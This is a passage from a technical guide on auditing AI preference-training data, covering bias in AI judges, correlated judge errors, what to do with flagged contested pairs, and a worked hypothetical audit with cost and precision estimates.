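An auditor can start with the examples that the model learns most easily. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that a network's outputs early in training can separate examples that contain a shortcut from the rest. *Say My Name* (2024) uses the examples that a model misclassifies most confidently to identify the shortcut it has learned. For preference data, an auditor can compare the easiest pairs with the most confidently misranked ones. If the chosen responses are long in the first group and short in the second, the model is relying on length. This comparison doesn't show whether the labels reflect a bias or a reasonable preference for detail.

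If the judge is still available, the auditor can test it directly. Showing each pair in both orders reveals position bias, but a judge that always prefers the longer response will pass this test. To find length bias, the auditor has to change a response's length while keeping its content as similar as possible, then have the judge compare the pair again.

Revel and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model. They had another language model rewrite a random 1 per cent of HH-RLHF in a different tone while preserving the meaning. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74 to 71 per cent. When the chosen text became less positive, the odds of the pair becoming misranked rose by 13 per cent. Rewriting can change more than tone, so the researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning and kept only those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not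 changed. An auditor who pads a response to test for length bias has the same problem, because padding can make the response worse.

Comparing judges from different developers can reveal a bias that only some of them have, including self-preference. If each judge favors responses from its own family, they will disagree about who won. But judges can also make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models answer 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference tasks for which 100 people had already answered every question. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human one, and found that the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

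$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.48, this gives 2.0. An unlimited number of such judges would raise it only to 2.1.

The panel did slightly better on a measure that accounts for human disagreement. Its mix of answers matched the human distribution about as closely as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 human answers per question would, depending on the task. In a separate test on online comments, a different panel of 32 judges matched the distribution of people's toxicity ratings no better than 1.5 human ratings per comment would. These are classification tasks and the study did not measure length or self-preference bias, so the numbers may differ for preference pairs. The results still show that unanimous agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that a label is unbiased.

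Li and colleagues also looked for ways to build a more independent panel. Using judges from different developers helped on only some tasks. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two with less accurate ones that made different errors worked better. This made the panel's errors more varied and slightly increased its accuracy on all four datasets. Changing the order of the answer options altered some of the judges' answers, but the new answers still tended to share the other judges' errors. Swapping the order can therefore correct for position bias without making the judges much more independent.

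Human labels on a random sample are the best check on errors that the judges share. The auditor should compare how often the judge and the annotators choose the longer response on the same pairs. If the judge chooses it on 90 per cent of 200 pairs and the annotators on 60 per cent, the difference is about seven times its standard error. If the figures are 65 and 60 per cent, 200 pairs are too few, and the auditor would need roughly 750 for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The sample should include pairs that the model learned easily, because a sample of only flagged pairs would miss most of the wrong labels that the bias caused.

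## What to do with a flagged pair

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor looking for contested values would rather collect them for flagged pairs than for random ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more likely a flagged pair is to be contested than a random one. The probability that a flagged pair is contested also limits what a developer can reasonably do to it without anyone reading it.

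### How much a flag is worth

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 are contested over values. An audit flags 2,000 pairs, of which 300 are contested. So 15 per cent of its flags are correct (its precision), and it flags 30 per cent of the contested pairs (its recall). Before the audit, any pair had a 10 per cent chance of being contested. A flag raises that chance to 15 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 8.75 per cent, because 700 of the 8,000 unflagged pairs are contested.

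These numbers aren't especially pessimistic. They would correspond to an AUROC of 0.60 if the audit's scores were normally distributed with the same spread for contested and other pairs. The best detector of strong disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* reached 0.648.

The auditor has to relabel an average of 6.7 flagged pairs to find one contested pair, compared with 10 random pairs. With five annotators per pair, that is 33 judgments instead of 50. The annotators Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired for Community Alignment cost $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a judgment takes two minutes, finding a contested pair costs about $31 to $100 from the flagged list and $47 to $150 from a random sample. The audit therefore saves a third of the annotation cost, minus the cost of training the models. But the flagged list contains only 300 contested pairs, and finding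 more requires searching the unflagged pairs, where contested pairs are rarer than in the dataset as a whole.

The cost also depends on how common contested pairs are. If the audit still flags 30 per cent of contested pairs and 19 per cent of the others, the figures for different datasets are:

| Share of pairs that are contested | Precision of the flags | Flagged pairs to relabel per contested pair | Random pairs to relabel per contested pair |
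|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 32 | 50 |
| 10% | 15% | 6.7 | 10 |
| 18% | 26% | 3.9 | 5.6 |

A pair with a 15 per cent chance of being contested is worth reading sooner than others, but treating every such pair as contested would be a mistake 85 per cent of the time.

### Five options

A developer with a list of flagged pairs can do several things with it, and each makes sense only under certain conditions:

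| Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Discard the pair | The pair teaches the model nothing useful, and removing it doesn't favor one side of a dispute |
| Flip the label | One response is really better, and the label probably names the other one |
| Collect more labels | The new annotators have settled views and come from the population whose views should count |
| Keep the full distribution of labels | Several people have judged the pair, and their votes roughly match that population's |
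| Model groups separately | The disagreement follows known groups, and each group has labeled enough pairs |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar set of rules based on what produced the label. They would exclude or downweight labels from people with no preference, and ask differently when people make up a preference on the spot. If the task itself confused annotators, they would fix the instructions or screen the annotators. Only genuine preferences should go into training as they are, with methods that can represent more than one view. But an auditor can't tell from a flag which of these rules applies.

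### Discarding and benchmark scores

Most of the evidence on discarding pairs comes from efforts to train better models, not to find contested values. Gao and colleagues got better results by dropping the hardest half of their data. Other studies, including *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, have favored harder pairs.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true score of every response, and counted a pair as easy if its two true scores were far apart. Easy pairs were consistently better, especially for smaller models, and kept their advantage when the researchers added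 noise to the scores. Training on the easiest 20 per cent often matched or beat training on all the data.

This is good evidence that pairs with nearly equal responses are a poor use of computation, but it doesn't apply to contested pairs, because an oracle gives each response one true score.

Without an oracle, developers use an ordinary reward model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used one to score the pairs in five public datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset about computer code, where a missing feature or a syntax error often makes the worse response obvious. The researchers then built a mixture, UltraMix, from pairs that had good prompts and useful subjects and in which the model scored the chosen response higher. UltraMix is 30 per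 cent smaller than the best of the five datasets, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

If a reward model contradicted 20 per cent of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, it would flag 2,000 pairs, as many as in the invented audit. Djuhera and colleagues call such pairs misaligned, and some surely are. But their benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. A developer could delete every label that favors the strict answer on meat without lowering the trained model's score on any of them.

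Some hard pairs are also useful if the model trains on them differently. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured difficulty by the gap between the scores that AI judges had given the two responses in UltraFeedback. DPO did worse as this gap shrank. One likely reason is that training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. They therefore used DPO for most of the data and then trained on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps using the loss

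$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response and y_{w,t} is the token at position t. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the chosen response more probable and ignores the rejected one. The method is called MixDPO, like the unrelated one that learns a distribution for β.

| Llama 3 8B trained with | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
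|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Gao and colleagues' method, which drops hard pairs | 8.9% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| DPO, then SFT on the hardest pairs | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is large, but the model did worse on Arena-Hard. In a closer comparison, Pang and colleagues kept the DPO stage the same and changed only what happened to the hard pairs afterward. Using those pairs for SFT gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than dropping them, but the benefit depended on moving few pairs. When the researchers raised the cutoff so that about half the dataset counted as hard, the win rate fell to 3.8 per cent, almost the same as before any preference training.

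These results are a reason not to discard hard pairs automatically, but they don't show how to represent disagreement. SFT on the meat pair would teach the model to write the permissive answer that won the vote, without teaching it that two people voted against that answer.

### Whose views a filter removes

A benchmark can miss the loss of minority labels, as the meat example shows. Among a thousand such pairs, a model that has learned the majority's preference misranks the roughly 320 whose labels favor the strict answer. If the developer discards every misranked pair, the remaining labels are unanimous, and nothing in them keeps the next model's margin small. A filter that removes pairs with a small absolute margin would either keep or remove all thousand, because their margins differ only in sign.

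The choice of reward model matters too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different social groups and found that the models consistently favored some groups over others. A filter based on such a model's margins could bias the data toward the same groups.

Literature searches found no study that measures whose views disappear when a developer discards hard preference pairs. The closest is *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025), which is about removing annotators. It uses two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, people who answered without properly doing the task. They had identified 19 among the 123 annotators of DICES-350 and 40 among the 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey about their work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators with three common measures of reliability and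 removed those with the lowest scores.

The measures worked best when they removed only the lowest 2 to 4 per cent. On the survey, removing people never identified spammers more accurately than leaving everyone in. Removing more than about 5 per cent moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators and usually reduced the variety of opinion. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the recognizable spammers tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority fairly often, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a sincere dissenter.

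Only two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered had the information they needed, and neither contains preference pairs. Filtering by training signals might behave differently. Some evidence on those signals comes from classification, where *DRoP* (2024) tested several ways of shrinking a dataset, including one based on forgetting events and one based on uncertainty during training. The methods often preserved average accuracy but made accuracy more uneven between classes. Removing hard examples also doesn't reliably help on subjects that divide people. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), it was no better than removing random examples on two datasets, though it helped on a third.

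Comparing demographic groups before and after filtering would be a sensible check, but it could miss a lot, because a filter can remove views that no demographic category captures. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well individual annotators' labels agreed with the majority's. Agreement averaged 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Yet many individual annotators agreed little with the majority.

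Some researchers remove minority preferences on purpose. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generation, tries to identify which label better matches the general public's preferences and to correct for "the negative influence of minority preferences", among which it counts noisy labels. This may be harmless when the minority has chosen an image of a hand with six fingers, but the same correction on the meat question would discard the views of 40 per cent of people.

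### When flipping works

Suppose 400 of the 2,000 flagged labels in the invented audit are mistakes. Flipping all 2,000 would correct those 400 but also reverse 1,600 that weren't mistakes, including 300 that are contested. Flipping a label therefore needs much stronger evidence than a single flag.

The largest success with flipping used labels that people had carefully verified to help decide which pairs to flip. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the automatic stage of selection, they trained one reward model only on the verified labels. A pair could pass without relabeling if its label agreed with that model and with either a group of AI judges or their best other reward model. They then reversed the labels of pairs from the discarded 14 million and added these pairs to the training data. The average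 score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The people who verified labels could use search engines and have code run for them. These tools help establish which of two answers is correct, but not whether eating meat is wrong. The benchmark gain therefore supports flipping labels that are factually or technically wrong, but it doesn't show what happened to sincere minority labels among the flipped pairs.

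In the same project, the gain from relabeling depended on how people did it. In a small experiment, the reward model's score improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on the task and what the user probably wanted, and by 3.2 points when they used the full procedure, including the tools. In a separate test, labels from AI judges without human examples to guide them added only 0.1 points.

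### Keeping the votes

If several people have already judged a pair, the developer can train on all their votes instead of the majority's choice. Most of the evidence for this comes from classification. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on sentence inference, politeness and hard-to-recognize photographs, once with majority labels and once with soft labels.

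| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| Photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' vote shares. Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced it by an average of 32 per cent, but the average in their own results is about 20 per cent, and only the reduction on photographs reaches 32. Soft labels also made the models' uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely. On sentence inference, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low. Accuracy did not fall on any task by more than chance would explain.

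A soft label from only five votes is imprecise. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested an alternative that trains the model on one vote per epoch, cycling through the votes. For the meat pair, the label might be A, B, A, A and B in five successive epochs. On a set of photographs with five to 50 votes each, cycling predicted the full distribution of human answers somewhat better than soft labels did. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the result is suggestive at best. With all the available votes, one random vote per epoch worked as well as soft labels, and both worked far better than majority labels.

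Cycling through the votes would be awkward for preference data because DPO often runs for only one to three epochs, so a model might be trained on only the first vote or two. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained for 200 epochs. A developer could put all five votes into the same epoch as separate rows, which takes five times the training compute, or use a soft label. A Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish division from indifference with either method, so the developer should keep the individual votes on file.

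### Modeling groups separately

When the disagreement is between known groups, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's labels, which mostly learns the largest group's preferences, then fine-tunes a copy on each smaller group's labels.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses much the same signal as UltraMix but does the reverse with it. It scores a minority's labeled pairs with a global reward model, discards those the model ranks the same way as the label, and trains a separate reward model for that minority on the rest. This makes sense if the remaining labels express a cultural difference, but the filter would also keep a misclick.

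Having several annotators from each group helps to distinguish systematic disagreement from spam. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and a separate correct label for each group. In simulations, the model could usually tell them apart. Accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.2 per cent as the spam rate rose from zero to 25 per cent, and some items had too few minority annotators for the model to tell the difference. A flagged pair with one label from one member of a minority gives such a model very little evidence.

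### An audit that others can check

An auditor should first split the data into groups by prompt, so that no model scores a pair whose prompt was in its training data. With five groups, the auditor trains five models, each on all but one group, and uses each model to score the group left out of its training. Repeating this with three random seeds takes 15 training runs and gives every pair three held-out margins. If possible, the auditor should use the model the developer intends to train. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that which pairs are worth training on depends on the model, so flags from a small substitute may not apply to that model.

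The next task is to allow for length and for the reference model's starting preference. One way is to fit the average held-out margin of each pair with a regression:

$$\hat{m} = a + b\,(\ell_w - \ell_l) + c\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + e$$

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, a, b and c are numbers to estimate, and e is whatever remains. A very negative e means the model ranks the pair worse than it ranks other pairs with similar lengths and a similar starting point. The VPN pair with the reply "You're welcome." would probably drop down the list after this adjustment. But if people with one view of a moral question tend to choose shorter answers, the adjustment will hide part of their disagreement by counting it as an effect of length, so the auditor should keep the unadjusted list as well.

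The auditor should settle the rule for flagging before collecting any new labels, then draw random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. In the invented audit, 400 of each would turn up about 60 contested pairs among the flagged and 35 among the unflagged. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. With 100 of each, it would be only 1.4 times, too little to show that flagged pairs are contested more often. Without the unflagged sample, the auditor would find a precision of 15 per cent but couldn't know that about 9 per cent of unflagged pairs are also contested, or estimate how many contested pairs the rule missed.

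Five annotators should then judge each sampled pair without knowing the original label or whether the audit flagged it. They should see the responses in random order and be able to declare a tie or a strong preference. For 800 pairs, this takes 4,000 judgments, compared with 50,000 for the whole dataset. The instructions should not define the right answer, because that would suppress the disagreement the auditor is looking for. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told the Community Alignment annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and values.

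It also helps to mix flagged and unflagged pairs within each session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction, and neither a majority vote nor a high rate of agreement would then reveal the problem. They haven't yet tested this hypothesis. But it takes little effort to record who judged each pair, when, how long they had been working and which tasks they had done before, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets usually lack most of this information.

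Annotators should also give a short reason for each choice, and see the others' reasons before confirming or changing it. Repeating a few pairs in a later session would help identify people without settled opinions, but not people who understand the task differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. At least two readers should independently sort the reasons by cause and report how often they agree.

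The results might look like this, if each pair has one main cause:

| Main finding | Of 400 flagged pairs | Of 400 unflagged pairs | Estimated total in 10,000 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested value | 60 | 35 | 1,000 | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong label | 80 | 8 | 560 | 20% | 71% |
| Taste or style | 120 | 100 | 2,600 | 30% | 23% |
| Unclear prompt | 40 | 32 | 840 | 10% | 24% |
| No real disagreement | 100 | 225 | 5,000 | 25% | 10% |

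The samples cover a fifth of the flagged pairs and a twentieth of the rest, so the totals are the flagged counts multiplied by 5 and the unflagged counts multiplied by 20. In this invented audit, flagged pairs are 3.6 times as likely as pairs in the whole dataset to have a wrong label, but only 1.5 times as likely to involve a contested value. Reporting a single precision for "problematic pairs" would hide that difference. The estimates also need error ranges, because even with 800 relabeled pairs, the recall of 30 per cent has a standard error of about four points.

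The developer can then correct the labels that annotators agree are wrong and rewrite or drop the unclear prompts. For contested pairs, it should keep the votes and decide openly how the model ought to answer. Before deleting anything else, it should count how many of the labels it plans to remove favor each side of each disputed question. If the filter would remove 320 labels for the strict answer on meat and none for the permissive one, applying it would favor the permissive answer, regardless of the effect on benchmark scores.
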